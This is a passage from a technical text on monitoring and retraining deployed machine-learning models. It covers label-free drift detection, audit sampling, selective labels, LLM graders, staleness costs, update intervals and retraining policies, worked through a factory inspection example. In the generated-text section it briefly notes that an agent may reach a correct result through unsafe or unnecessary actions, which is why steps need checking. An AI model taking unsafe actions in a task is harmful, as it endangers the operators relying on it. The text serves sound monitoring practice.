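An operator may only need to know whether the model has become worse, not by how much. Many models could fit the same training photographs equally well. They give similar answers on familiar photographs but disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so more of them must be wrong. More disagreement on live inputs than on held-out inputs is therefore a sign that the model has become worse.

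Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring). Training and storing thousands of separate models would be expensive. D3M instead gives the model a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input, and random draws from that range take the place of alternative models. The procedure is as follows:

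1. Draw a random set of held-out cases, for example 200.
2. Make 5,000 alternative sets of answers for those cases, and record the largest share of answers on which any set differs from the model's own.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to find out how large the maximum disagreement normally is.
4. Calculate the same maximum for 200 live cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the level that only 10% of the held-out sets reached.

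For example, if only 10% of the held-out sets had a maximum disagreement above 8.5%, a maximum of 12% on today's housings would raise an alarm. That 10% is also the expected rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. None of the steps needs labels for the live cases, and the monitoring computer doesn't need the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tried D3M on three changes that were known to make models worse. They trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same everyday objects, and a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital. These are the shares of tests in which D3M raised an alarm:

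| Live cases per test | Heart disease | Everyday objects | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Given 50 photographs of everyday objects, a test for changes in the mix of classes a model outputs raised an alarm only 12% of the time, hardly more than the 10% allowed for false alarms. Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, raised one 83% of the time, but it needs the training data and has to train models during operation.

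The detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which false alarms stayed below 10% on held-out data, and some runs failed that condition. An operator could apply the same check before deployment. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the method's settings partly by how well it detected the changes being tested, and an operator can't do that for a change that hasn't happened yet. Even among the counted runs, the detection rate for heart disease with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

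A test on hospital records gives better evidence about false alarms. According to their project page, Nguyen and colleagues used data from GEMINI, a Canadian collection of hospital records, covering more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals. They trained a model on records up to mid-2017 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Over the following years the patient data changed, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few false alarms, while detectors that measure only the distance between old and new data raised frequent alarms. In a second test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed patients over 85 into the new data. The model's performance dropped, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

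D3M can miss a problem even when the inputs have changed and the model has become worse. If the alternative models already disagree as much on held-out cases as on live ones, the chance of an alarm is about the same as the false-alarm rate. This is more likely with a poorly trained model, because many alternatives fit the data as well as it does. In theory, the method therefore works better for accurate models, which need monitoring least at the start.

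### Changes that no label-free method can detect

Suppose the customer lowers the permitted scratch length from two millimetres to one. Of the 10,000 housings the factory makes each week, 300 have scratches between one and two millimetres long. The model still passes them all, but those decisions are now wrong, so the error rate rises from 4% to 7%.

The photographs, the scores and the reject rate are the same as last week, so confidence-based estimation gives the same accuracy estimate. PAPE finds no difference between the live and reference photographs, so it leaves the calibration unchanged. The alternative models in D3M all learned the old rule, so their predictions agree as much as before.

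No label-free method can detect a change in the true answers alone, because every such method calculates its result from live inputs, the model and past labelled data. If the input distribution and the model stay the same, the distribution of the result does too, however the true answers have changed. Białek and colleagues note that estimating performance without labels requires an assumption about the kind of change.

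*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* includes a simulated case in which a classifier with 22 input features got worse while a standard test found no significant change in the three features that mattered most to its predictions. A cruder comparison across all 22 features raised occasional alerts, but these also occurred before the drift began and did not track its size, so an operator who relied on them would have investigated at the wrong times.

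### Random audits

The operator therefore needs some fresh labels, and a random audit is the most dependable way to get them. The factory picks housings at random from everything the line has made, both passed and rejected, and has an inspector check them without seeing the model's decision. To measure an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the audit needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

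labelled cases. If the error rate is about 5% and the margin is one percentage point, n = 3.84 · 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. The number doesn't depend on how many housings the factory makes, as long as it makes many more than that. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels:

| Margin around an error rate of 5% | Labelled cases | Days at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 457 | 5 |
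| 1 point | 1,825 | 19 |
| 0.5 points | 7,300 | 73 |

So a plant with one part-time inspector can measure its error rate accurately about once a month. It can notice a large increase within a day, because that takes less precision. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 20%, a single day's 100 audits would contain about 20 errors instead of 5.

Audits are less efficient for measuring missed faults. In the normal week above, 40 of the 9,280 housings the model passed were faulty, or about one in 230. An audit of 1,825 passed housings would find about eight of them, too few to tell whether the number of missed faults had risen by a quarter.

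The factory can learn more from each label by auditing doubtful cases more often and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose 900 of a day's 1,000 housings have low scores and the other 100 have scores that are high or near the threshold. The factory checks one in ten of the 900 and half of the 100, which makes 140 audits. If the inspector finds one error in the first group and eight in the second, the estimate is 1 · 10 + 8 · 2 = 26 errors, or 2.6%. Dividing the nine errors by 140 audits would give 6.4%, because the audit overrepresents doubtful cases. However, finding one more or one fewer error among the low scores changes the day's estimate by a percentage point.

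*MLDemon* (2021), a method by Ginart and colleagues, combines unlabelled data with a small number of labels to keep a running estimate of the model's accuracy. Within a fixed budget, it decides when to audit the model by asking an expert for more labels. It aims to request few labels while the unlabelled data look normal and more when they change.

For example, a factory can afford to label 1,200 housings in twelve weeks. It could label 100 every week, or it could label 60 a week and keep 480 labels in reserve. If the photographs then change for three weeks, it can use the reserve to label 220 housings in each of those weeks. At an error rate of 4%, the standard error of the weekly estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.3 percentage points in those three weeks, which are the most likely to matter, and rises to 2.5 points in the other nine.

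The 60 weekly labels have to continue even when the photographs look normal, because a new specification would not change the photographs. If labels were collected only after the inputs changed, a new specification would never trigger their collection. According to *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), a survey of threats and practices, Ginart and colleagues validated MLDemon on eight realistic data streams.

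### When rejected parts are never checked

Many operators have plenty of labels, but only for cases the model accepted. If the factory scraps every rejected housing and pressure-tests the rest, it learns which faults the model missed but never learns which rejected housings were sound. Statisticians call these selective labels because the model's decisions determine which cases get labeled.

The resulting error rate can be badly wrong. In the normal week, the pressure test finds 40 faults among the 9,280 housings that passed, so the measured error rate is 0.4%. The true rate is 4%, because the model also rejected 360 sound housings. Suppose a reflection on the lens makes the model reject another 1,000 sound housings a week. The pressure test still finds 40 faults, this time among 8,280 housings, so the measured error rate rises only to 0.5%, while the true rate rises to 14%. The operator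 would notice the share of rejected housings rise from 7.2% to 17.2%, but couldn't tell from the labels whether the model or the castings had caused it.

The opposite gap occurs when inspectors check only what the model flags, as in the carpet plants mentioned earlier.

Confidence-based estimation does not make up for the missing labels. If every labelled housing scored below the threshold, the operator has no reference cases for checking what a score of 0.8 means, and would have to assume that the calibration for low scores also holds for high ones.

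The remedy is to check a random sample of the rejected cases. This is easy in the factory because the housings are still there. If an inspector checks 36 of the week's 720 rejects and finds that 18 are sound, the estimate is 360 false rejects, with a 95% range from about 240 to 480. This rough estimate would still reveal the extra 1,000 within a week. A bank can't check rejected loan applications so easily. It would have to lend to some applicants whom the model had turned down and wait to see whether they repaid. Lending to even a small random share of them costs money, which the bank has to weigh against not knowing for years how many good customers it loses. The same selection also affects which cases a new version of the model is trained on.

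### Generated text

A label is harder to define for a model that writes text. A factory might use a language model to answer technicians' questions from its machine manuals. There are many good ways to explain how to replace a seal, so software can't check an answer just by comparing it with a stored one. Someone has to judge whether the answer is correct, whether it addresses the question and whether the manual supports it.

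Naveed and colleagues note that such systems need separate checks for retrieval and for writing. If the assistant gives the wrong torque for a bolt, it may have found the wrong page or misreported the right one. The operator would fix the search index in the first case and the model or its instructions in the second. For agents that carry out several steps, the operator also needs to check the steps, because an agent can reach a correct result through an unsafe action or many unnecessary ones.

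Since people can't read every answer, operators often have a second language model grade them. The grades are outputs of a model and have an error rate of their own. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's answers are bad. The grader flags 80% of the bad answers, but also 10% of the good ones. It then flags 13.5% of all answers, nearly three times the true share. If the operator knows both rates, the true share follows from

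share of bad answers = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

which here is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%.

People have to grade a random sample of the same answers to measure the two rates, and repeat this from time to time. If the false-flag rate rises from 10% to 12% because technicians start asking about a new machine, the grader flags 15.4% of answers and the formula gives 7.7%. The estimate has then risen by more than half, although the assistant is no worse. An update to the grader could have the same effect. A grader may also make the same mistakes as the assistant, particularly if both come from the same base model, and then it flags few of the answers that both get wrong. Zhang and colleagues' method of correcting synthetic labels with a small number of true ones also applies here, if people grade a random sample and not just the flagged answers.

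User feedback is cheaper, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative group. For example, an assistant might give 2,000 answers a day, 5% of them bad. If 5% of the people who get a bad answer click "thumbs down" and 0.2% of the others do, it would get about nine clicks a day. If the share of bad answers doubled, it would get about 14. The daily count would vary by about three through chance, so the operator would need several days to be confident of the change. Users can also only report mistakes they notice, and a technician may not notice a wrong torque value in a fluent, detailed answer. Feedback is therefore more useful for finding individual bad answers than for estimating how many there are.

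Little published evidence shows how reliable these methods are in live systems. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. This shortage is greatest for generative systems, where most of the evidence comes from vendors and other sources outside the academic literature. A grader's agreement with people in a vendor's test is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with a plant's own technicians, so the operator has to measure that agreement separately.

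### Renewing baselines as the model changes

Label-free methods compare a model's current outputs with a baseline that is specific to one version of the model. The calibration describes what that version's scores mean, the normal disagreement in D3M comes from its last layer, and the usual share of rejects depends on its decisions. With batch updates, engineers can recalculate these baselines when they test each release. The baselines then stay valid for that model until the next release, though they may not hold for new inputs.

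With real-time updates, the model can move away from its baselines within hours. If it learns from the night-shift inspector's verdicts to pass shallow cracks, a cracked housing that used to score 0.9 might now score 0.1. The old calibration gives both the earlier decision to reject the housing and the new decision to pass it a 90% chance of being right. The estimated accuracy therefore stays the same, although these decisions have gone from right to wrong. The live photographs haven't changed, so PAPE's correction for changed inputs doesn't change the estimate.

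If the factory has a holdout set with trustworthy labels, refitting the calibration on it would expose the error. Running the current model on the housings in the set would show that far more than 10% of those that score 0.1 are faulty. This works only if the model has never learned from the holdout set. In a real-time system, any labelled case may enter the stream that the model learns from, so the software has to exclude these housings explicitly. The set also needs new cases and, after a change in the specification, new labels for the old ones.

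Renewing the baselines also takes time. Nguyen and colleagues needed less than five minutes to train and calibrate D3M on the small heart-disease data, but up to an hour on the tissue slides and the hospital records. A model that changes every few seconds can't have a new baseline for each change. The operator could take a snapshot of the model every hour, calculate its baselines and use them until the next ones are ready. An alarm might then come from updates to the model since the snapshot rather than from a change in the housings. To find out which, the software can run the snapshot and the current model on the same recent photographs. If only the current model's reject share has jumped, the updates caused it.

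## Deciding when to update and what a quality check costs

Every update costs money and can introduce new faults, so an operator shouldn't release one at every alarm. Waiting also costs money, because the deployed model keeps losing quality while engineers collect data and test. The operator has to measure how quickly the model loses quality before weighing an update against waiting.

### Measuring staleness

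The pump factory can do this with snapshots it already has. It freezes the version from the end of each month and runs all the frozen versions on labelled housings from later months. Suppose it gets these error rates:

| Newest training data | Early February | Early March | Early April | Early May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| End of February | | 4.1% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
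| End of March | | | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| End of April | | | | 4.6% |

The January version's error rate rises by 5.0 points in three months. The loss from ageing is 4.4 points, measured by comparing the January version with the newest version on the same housings, as Ji and colleagues did with their medical models. Versions one month older than the newest are 1.5 points worse on average, and versions two months older are about 3 points worse. Ageing therefore raises the model's error rate by about 0.05 points a day.

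*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), a study of language models, reduces such a table to one number, the temporal degradation score. It fits a straight line to the gaps between the models for each test period, then averages the slopes. The table needs more than one test period because, as *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out, comparing an old and a new model on a single later period shows whether retraining helped in that period, but not whether quality falls over time.

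The newest version may also be better simply because it has learned from more photographs. *Mind the Gap* (2021) removed this effect by training 11 language models on equally large datasets, each from a period six months earlier than the previous one, and testing them all on texts from 2018 and 2019. Measuring the effect of ageing alone requires datasets of equal size, but a factory that only wants to know whether to update can leave the extra photographs in, because a real update would include them too.

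### How quickly different models age

A model's performance doesn't always decline steadily as the time between updates grows. *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) compared retraining every one, three, five, seven and nine days for a model that ranks graphics processors by their risk of failure. Retraining every three days gave about the same share of correct warnings among the top-ranked processors as daily retraining, but the share dropped significantly at five days or more. The pattern was similar in three successive months, so the researchers chose three days.

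Models that predict shop sales can go much longer without retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, tested ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none for a year. For nearly all the models, the error of the sales forecasts rose by less than 5% even without retraining, and on the weekly data, less frequent retraining reduced the error. The forecast ranges that shops use to plan safety stock worsened more on the daily data, though by no more than about 6%. Monthly retraining often took 75% less computing time than weekly retraining.

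Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets, so a shop whose customers suddenly change their habits shouldn't rely on this result. A follow-up study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that less frequent retraining also made the forecasts more stable. That helps a shop that has already ordered stock based on an earlier forecast.

Parts of one system can age at different speeds. The advertising system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) uses one model to summarise each user's history in advance and a second to rank ads using the summary. Summaries that were five days old reduced the system's gain by 0.38 points, while a summarising model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40. Per day of age, the old summaries reduced the gain about four times as much as the old model did, although the paper concludes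 that an old model does much more damage.

### Monolith and LiveUpdate

Recommendation systems have the strongest case for updates within minutes, because people's interests shift while they are using an app. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), an influential early account from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes a system whose training machines learn from clicks as they arrive and regularly copy the changed parameters to the serving machines.

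Most of Monolith's parameters are in tables with a row of numbers for each user and each item. Only a small fraction of the rows change in any minute, so Monolith copies those rows every minute and the rest of the model once a day. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes instead of the whole model, which is several terabytes.

To find out how much frequent copying helps, Liu and colleagues used seven days of public data on advertising clicks from the company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and replayed the last two in pieces. The serving model was scored on each piece before the training model learned from it, and then received the new parameters. Smaller pieces meant more frequent updates:

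| Approximate interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7966 | 0.7942 |
| 1 hour | 0.7978 | 0.7944 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7980 | 0.7943 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the gains in the table shrink quickly. Shortening it from five hours to one added 0.0012 to the AUC, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.0002.

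They also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, the AUC with real-time updates was between 14.0% and 18.1% higher than with batch training. They don't report how old the batch-trained model was, so the test can't show how much of that gain an hourly or daily batch update would have achieved.

Larger models are harder to copy frequently. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, calculate that sending a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link would take over four hours. Sending a tenth of it would take more than 26 minutes. In a ByteDance system they measured, more than a tenth of the table entries changed within ten minutes. A 200-terabyte model changing at that rate would accumulate changes faster than the link could send them.

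Their system, LiveUpdate, avoids most of this traffic by training on the serving machines, whose main processors were never more than about 20% busy. It leaves the large tables unchanged and learns a small correction to them, calculated as the product of two thin tables. For a table with a million rows of 64 numbers, a correction four numbers wide needs about 4 million numbers instead of 64 million. LiveUpdate adjusts the width and drops inactive rows, which keeps the extra memory at about 2%. Updating every five minutes took three to five minutes of training per hour. On one dataset, copying every changed parameter that often would have taken more than 60 minutes per hour.

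Yu and colleagues compared the average AUC over an hour with what a system would achieve by sending every changed parameter every ten minutes:

| Method | Avazu (public) | Criteo (public) | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19% | −2.24% | −1.29% |
| Sending only the largest 5% of changes | −0.05% | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| LiveUpdate | +0.09% | +0.20% | +0.12% |

The 2.24% loss after an hour without updates is surprisingly large, since a model in the Monolith experiment lost less than 0.004 of AUC on Criteo's data after two days without them. The two experiments used different models and training, and Yu and colleagues started from a snapshot taken after the first day. A model that early in training probably still improved with any extra data, old or new, so the 2.24% may overstate the loss from staleness. LiveUpdate also needs a full copy of the model every hour to stop its errors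 from accumulating, and the results come from an eight-machine test cluster without live users.

### The best interval between updates

The factory can use its staleness table to calculate the cost of waiting to update. A loss of 0.05 points a day on 1,000 housings adds one wrong decision per day every two days. If a wrong decision costs 80 euros on average, the daily cost is 40 euros when the model is one day old, 80 euros when it is two days old, and so on.

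Let a be this growth (40), c the cost of an update (2,000 euros) and T the number of days between updates. Over one interval the loss adds up to aT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height aT. Adding the cost of the update and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

cost per day = c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero:

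T = √(2c/a)

For the factory, T = √(4,000/40), or 10 days. Other intervals would cost this much:

| Days between updates | Updates, euros per day | Ageing, euros per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 7 | 286 | 140 | 426 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 14 | 143 | 280 | 423 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 30 | 67 | 600 | 667 |

The total hardly changes between 7 and 14 days, so the factory doesn't need precise estimates. If it estimated the growth at 10 euros when it was actually 40, it would update every 20 days and pay only 25% more than necessary. Making updates cheaper has a larger effect. If automation cut the cost of an update to 500 euros, the best interval would be five days and the total would fall from 400 to 200 euros a day.

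The formula can also cover abrupt changes if they come at random. Suppose the customer changes the specification about once every 50 days, and each change costs the factory 2,000 euros a day until the next update. On average, the next update comes T/2 days after a change, so the expected loss is (2,000/50) · T/2 euros a day. This is the same as aT/2 with a = 40, and the best interval is again ten days.

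It doesn't fit a loss whose rate of growth changes sharply. The model for graphics processors hardly got worse for three days and then got much worse, so the researchers were better off choosing the longest interval that ended before the drop. In the Monolith experiment, the loss grew fastest at the start and then levelled off. In such cases the operator can add up the measured losses for each possible interval and choose the one with the lowest total.

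### The price of a quality check

A three-day quality check means the serving model is always three days older, which adds 3 · 40 = 120 euros a day to the cost. This amount is the same for every update interval, so the best interval is still ten days, but each ten-day cycle costs 1,200 euros more.

In return, the check keeps some faulty versions out of service. If 5% of releases are faulty and the check catches 80% of them, it prevents a faulty release in 4% of cycles. It pays for itself if

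0.05 · 0.80 · cost of a faulty release > 1,200 euros

which means that a faulty release has to cost more than 30,000 euros. If the check also took 400 euros of inspectors' time, the figure would be 40,000.

The cost of a faulty release depends largely on how long it stays in service. Suppose a bad version raises the error rate from 4% to 10%. At 1,000 housings a day, it makes 60 extra wrong decisions a day, which cost 4,800 euros. If nobody notices until the next release ten days later, the fault costs 48,000 euros and the check is worth having. The control chart described earlier would probably raise an alarm after about four days, two for the inspectors to label 500 housings and two for the label delay. If the factory then restored the old snapshot at once, the fault would cost about 19,200 euros, less than the 30,000 the check needs to prevent. But if the bad version let through cracked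 housings that led to a recall, the loss could be far above 30,000 euros.

A shorter check may be better. Suppose a one-day check costs 400 euros per cycle and catches 60% of the faulty releases. It is worth running if a faulty release costs more than about 13,300 euros. The two extra days of the longer check cost another 800 euros and catch faults in a further 1% of all releases, so they are worthwhile only if a faulty release costs more than 80,000 euros.

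The factory will find it hard to know whether 5% is the right share. With 36 releases a year, it would expect about two faulty ones but could easily see none or four by chance. It would need several years of records for a reliable estimate, so it should test its decision against a range of values.

For recommendation models, even a check of less than an hour can be a significant delay. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that the company cut the delay between training and serving from between three and six hours in 2021 to about a minute. Teams that own models can choose from three levels of checking. The most thorough takes tens of minutes and then tries the new version on a tenth of the serving machines for 15 minutes. A lighter one takes a few minutes, and the lightest sends updates in real time after only basic checks and relies on quick rollback.

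The Monolith figures give a rough idea of how much the delay from the thorough check would lower the AUC. Shortening the interval from five hours to one made the model about two hours fresher on average and raised its AUC by 0.0012. At that rate, a 45-minute check would lower the AUC by about 0.0005, or 0.06%. Yu and colleagues cite company reports in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%, so even this small loss could matter.

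Meta justifies the lightest level by assuming that failures are rare and that the harm they do is smaller than the long-term benefit of real-time updates. The factory makes the same comparison, but Meta doesn't publish the failure rates or costs behind its own. Meta uses the thorough check for full snapshots, which can differ greatly from the version in service.

### Schedules, triggers and cost-aware rules

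A fixed schedule updates the model even when nothing has changed. An operator can instead retrain when the error rate passes a limit, or when a drift detector such as ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors, raises an alarm. Both triggers seem less wasteful than a schedule, but they take time to detect a change. When the pump model's error rate rose from 4% to 6%, the control chart took ten days to raise an alarm. A schedule with releases every ten days would have updated the model five days after the rise, on average. A trigger is more useful when changes are rare and large, because scheduled updates can then be far apart and the alarm comes quickly.

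Triggers based only on the latest change can miss slow drift. *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) simulated eight devices that each keep a copy of a central model and decide when to fetch a new one. The central model drifted slowly and also changed abruptly six times. Rules that added up small changes until the total passed a threshold fetched 74 or 84 copies on average, compared with 28 for a rule that checked each change separately. Their total cost was still lower, because the devices spent less time using outdated copies.

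Cost-aware rules compare the expected benefit of an update with its price. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) introduced a method called CARA, which weighs the cost of retraining against a staleness cost, the loss expected from keeping a model trained on older data. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, argue that CARA relies too heavily on the data staying almost the same. They express the trade-off as a ratio:

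α = cost of retraining / (cost of one error · predictions per period)

For the factory and a ten-day period, α = 2,000 / (80 · 10,000) = 0.0025, so retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 0.25 percentage points for one period.

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings. If there are T periods, and training one period later changes the error rate by at most L, the limit is T − √(α/L). If the limit is below 1, the operator should never retrain. With 12 periods and L = 0.005, the limit falls below 1 only if retraining costs more than about 484,000 euros, so it is useful mainly for models that are very expensive to retrain.

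For ordinary cases they propose a method that forecasts how well present and future versions will perform:

1. Score past versions on later data, as in the staleness table.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how much the data has changed.
3. Use it to forecast the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the old version, including the uncertainty.
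4. Retrain if the cost that retraining would exceed only 5% of the time is lower than the same figure for keeping the old version.

On Australian electricity data, Regol and colleagues compared the method with the best retraining schedule in hindsight. When the retraining cost was set high (α = 0.9), the method almost never retrained, and its total cost was 2.69, compared with 2.68 for the best schedule. A trigger using ADWIN retrained once on average, and its total cost was 3.27. When the retraining cost was set low (α = 0.1), the method retrained 2.5 times on average, compared with 5.6 for the best schedule. Its total cost was 2.24, compared with 1.93 for the best schedule and 2.39 for the better of two ADWIN settings.

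The method had the lowest total on six of seven datasets when averaged over a range of retraining costs, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. The method's lead was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on restaurant reviews. ADWIN may also have been at a disadvantage because it monitored the mix of labels instead of the model's errors. The main experiments fitted the regression to seven earlier periods, which the factory would have after about ten weeks.

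A factory with a fixed budget has a different problem, because money spent on an unnecessary update isn't available for the next one. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, handle this with a running debt:

new debt = max(0, old debt + cost of any update − allowance)

If an update uses 1 unit of resources and the allowance is 0.1 per step, each update adds 0.9 to the debt, and it takes nine steps without updates to remove that debt. The rule, RCCDA, updates the model when a multiple of the expected gain is larger than the debt plus 0.4. It estimates the gain from how far the current loss is above the lowest so far and how much it has risen since the last step. Just after an update, the expected gain must therefore be larger to trigger another, but a large enough loss can still do so.

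Piaseczny and colleagues tested the RCCDA rule on pictures whose style changed over time and on handwritten digits from different sources. In all eight combinations of data and drift in their main comparison, it was more accurate than a schedule with the same budget. When the picture style changed in random bursts, RCCDA averaged 73.0% accuracy and the schedule 55.3%. When the digits changed slowly, the difference was only 1.5 points, much less than the variation between runs. A simple error threshold with a budget was more accurate than the schedule in most cases, but clearly less accurate when the changes were slow and repeated. Every update in these tests consisted of a few training steps and took effect at once, and the rules always had fresh labels.

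### Retraining policies in 3,933 runs

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a schedule, an error threshold and ADWIN with no retraining, and included the delay before a new version takes effect. Its 3,933 runs used a simple linear classifier with two possible answers. The model stayed fixed between retrainings in half of the comparison and also learned from every labelled case in the other half, as it would under real-time updates.

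Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with a switch every 1,000 cases. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. Training and rollout together lasted between 3 and 2,050 cases, and the old version stayed in service in the meantime. Other runs used 50,000-case streams built from records of network attacks (LUFlow) and consumer loans (LendingClub).

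The table gives average accuracy after the change. The first column shows a model that learned from every case and never retrained, and the other columns show models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Data | Learns from every case | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 77.4% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network attacks | 96.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
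| Consumer loans | 71.5% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

When the model learned from every case, the retraining policy made almost no difference. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for a practical difference, which required, among other things, a gap of more than two percentage points. On the loan data, scheduled retraining was 1.3 points worse than no retraining, because each retraining on a small set of recent cases erased some of what the model had learned. For fixed models, 44 of 54 comparisons met the standard.

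The schedule did best for fixed models overall, but not for every kind of drift. On the artificial data, the average accuracies after the change were:

| Policy for a fixed model | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Under recurring drift, scheduled updates match the switches in the data only by chance, while a trigger tends to fire soon after each switch. However, the error threshold's lead under recurring drift was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, whereas the schedule's leads under abrupt and gradual drift were.

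The two triggers failed for opposite reasons. When drift was gradual, ADWIN often missed it and used only 30% of its budget. The error threshold fired too early, and when training was quick, it used its whole budget before the change. The threshold was 27%, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. The policy averaged errors over 200 cases, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. A control chart would have put it near 33%.

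A slower pipeline accidentally improved the error-threshold policy. When training and rollout took 520 cases, the policy couldn't retrain again until both finished, so it still had some budget left when the change came. Its accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average. The schedule's advantage may therefore come partly from a badly set trigger. RCCDA's debt also spaces out updates, which could help explain why it beat a schedule in its own tests. Dasari didn't test a trigger with a deliberate waiting time.

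When training was slow, the schedule carried out fewer retrainings than planned. With a budget of 20 retrainings, it was due to retrain every 500 cases, but each new version took 520 cases to arrive. The system could prepare only one version at a time, so it skipped every second retraining and carried out about 10. Similarly, a factory that plans releases every three days would end up releasing every six if training, testing and rollout took three and a half days and it could handle only one version at a time. In the study, going from the shortest to the longest of the three main delays lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than a point under abrupt and gradual drift, but by 4.9 points under recurring drift.

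The results may not hold for the neural networks that factories use to inspect photographs, because learning from single cases can affect a large network differently from a linear model. The labels also arrived immediately, unlike the inspectors' verdicts on the pump line. Dasari expects label delay to make triggers worse.

Evidence from real data is limited too. The study used only three versions of each real stream and added artificial drift to them. Dasari had rejected three of five candidate datasets as unsuitable for the comparison. On one, which contained pump-sensor readings, the model was more than 99.97% accurate both before and after the change. In another, on payment fraud, 190 of 428 inputs had changed, but the model did not become consistently worse. The remaining two datasets had severe drift. On the network data, a model that was never retrained was right in only 28.7% of cases,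 worse than guessing, so the study probably overstates how much retraining helps when drift is milder. It also didn't test wrong labels like those from the night-shift inspector.

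## Checking a batch update before and during release

With batch updates, engineers can test a new version before any housing depends on its output. They usually run several checks, because a fault that passes one may fail another. On the pump line, the sequence might look like this:

| Check | Faults it can catch | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Corrupted photographs or verdicts | Minutes |
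| Holdout set from after the training period | A version that suits last month better than this week | Four days to collect 1,000 verdicts, minutes to run |
| Comparison with the serving model, overall and by subgroup | A version that is worse than the one it would replace | Minutes, on the same verdicts |
| Shadow run | Faults in the live software, disagreements with the serving model | About five days |
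| Canary release | Harm that occurs only when the line acts on the outputs | About six days |
| Staged rollout | Faults that affect only some lines or cameras | A day or more per stage |

When a routine release gets one day of testing, engineers have time only for checks on stored data. They can reserve slower checks for larger changes, such as a new type of network, because the model in use becomes more outdated while those checks run. In regulated fields, some changes also need legal approval.

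### Validating the training data

Data validation checks for corrupted records before a new version is trained on them. The simplest form is a list of rules, such as that every photograph must have the right dimensions and every verdict must be either "sound" or "faulty". *Data validation for machine learning* (Breck and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation system at Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day.

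Rules like these miss data that is valid but wrong. If a camera update swaps the red and blue channels, every photograph still has the right format. If the factory then trains a new version of the model on that week's photographs and tests it on others from the same week, the new version passes because both sets contain the same fault. It starts to fail once a technician repairs the camera.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz et al., 2023) describes the same problem at Meta. If a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound, a ranking model retrained before the repair learns from faulty audio measurements, and its predictions get worse again after the repair. Fixing such a bug often takes longer than the interval between retrainings, so several versions of the model in a row can learn from the faulty data.

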